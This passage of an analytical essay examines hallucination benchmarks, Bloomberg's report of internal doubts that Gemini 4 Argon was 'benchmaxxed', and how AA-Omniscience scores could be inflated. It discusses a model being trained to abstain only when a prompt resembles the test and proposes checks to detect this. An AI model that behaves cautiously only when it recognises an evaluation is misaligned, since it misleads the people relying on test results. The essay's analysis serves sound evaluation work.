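Argon's very low error share would be less impressive if Google had tuned the model to do well on tests. Google began releasing Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. That day, Bloomberg reported that some people inside the company doubted that Argon's benchmark results reflected its usefulness. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered the report and Google's response the next day.

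鲍's Chinese article *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* gives the fullest account of the accusation. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Gemini 4 did well on common benchmarks but less well when employees used it for real work, especially coding. One source singled out front-end design, which determines how a website or app looks and responds. Two people familiar with the model said it seemed to suffer from "benchmaxxing", the industry's word for pursuing test scores at the expense of usefulness. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, which makes benchmarks itself, compared this to a parent boasting about a child's SAT score.

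Google called the claims about weak coding inaccurate and referred Bloomberg to remarks that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had made at a conference the week before. He had expressed the utmost confidence in the team and said that Google was certainly at the frontier, but he spoke before the report appeared and did not address its specific claims. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026) reports a more direct rebuttal from an employee familiar with the model's development, who told Bloomberg that Google had tested the models rigorously and denied that they did poorly on messy, real coding tasks. Employees evidently disagreed, and neither side published results that would settle the matter.

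None of the reported doubts concern hallucination, but they could still be relevant to it, because a company that tunes a model for coding benchmarks might also tune one for AA-Omniscience. It could do that in two quite different ways.

Argon's result is unlikely to come from the company training it on the answers. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original questions, and when it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions in October, the average difference was 0.2 points, with a correlation of 0.991. A single model could still be an exception, but memorized answers would produce high accuracy, and Argon's accuracy of 48% is far below Fable 5.2's. Argon stands out because it rarely answers when it would be wrong, and training on the answers would not teach it to do this.

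The company could instead train the model to be cautious whenever a prompt resembles the one in the test. Comparing public with private questions would not reveal this, because both come with the same instructions. Artificial Analysis (2026) has given private test sets more weight in its index to prevent gaming, but that does not solve this problem. A better check would be to measure how often Argon declines the same questions when a user asks them casually, without mentioning confidence or penalties. If it then guessed freely, its 2% error share would be weak evidence of how reliable it is in ordinary use.

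Developers have a reason to care about this rate. In the index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The change from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra therefore adds about 3.3 points on the index, 2.7 of them from the lower hallucination rate. Those weights are too recent to have influenced Argon's training, although the test was already part of the index before then.

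Under the formula, a very knowledgeable model can also lose points for correctly answering one more question. With 79 correct answers, 12 errors and 9 other responses, Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had refused, the rate would rise to 60%, because the 12 errors would be divided by 20 responses that were not correct instead of 21. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14.

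### Why the tests cannot identify the training

These tests measure a model's behavior, which different kinds of training can produce. GPT-6.1 Terra's results look like those of a successful experiment with a ternary reward, in which errors fall sharply and most correct answers remain. But, as with GPT-5, training on worked examples or preferences could have had a similar effect. OpenAI might also have trained the model to follow instructions better in general. Since the AA-Omniscience prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong, a model that follows instructions more closely will abstain more often on this test, even if its developer never rewarded abstention.

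The model may not have needed new training on abstention. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, switching on thinking more than tripled Qwen3-8B's abstention rate without changing its parameters. A change in default reasoning effort can therefore be mistaken for the effect of new training. This effect is probably small for OpenAI's recent models, since Astra made only slightly more errors at its maximum setting than at high effort.

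A rise in correct answers is just as ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues found that larger openly available models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more reliable, which suggests that size and pretraining matter more for knowledge than for restraint. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may be a larger model, though prices can differ for other reasons. Reinforcement learning or longer thinking can also improve recall. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as much text as Fable 5 across the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, so some of its small gain in accuracy might come from the extra text rather than from more knowledge.

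Testers could separate what a model knows from how willing it is to answer by asking the same questions again and telling the model to guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, it correctly answered only about a tenth of the questions it would otherwise have declined. If GPT-6.1 Terra is similar, telling it to guess would raise its accuracy on AA-Omniscience from 48% to about 51% and its error share from 18% to about 49%, almost as high as GPT-5.6 Terra's.
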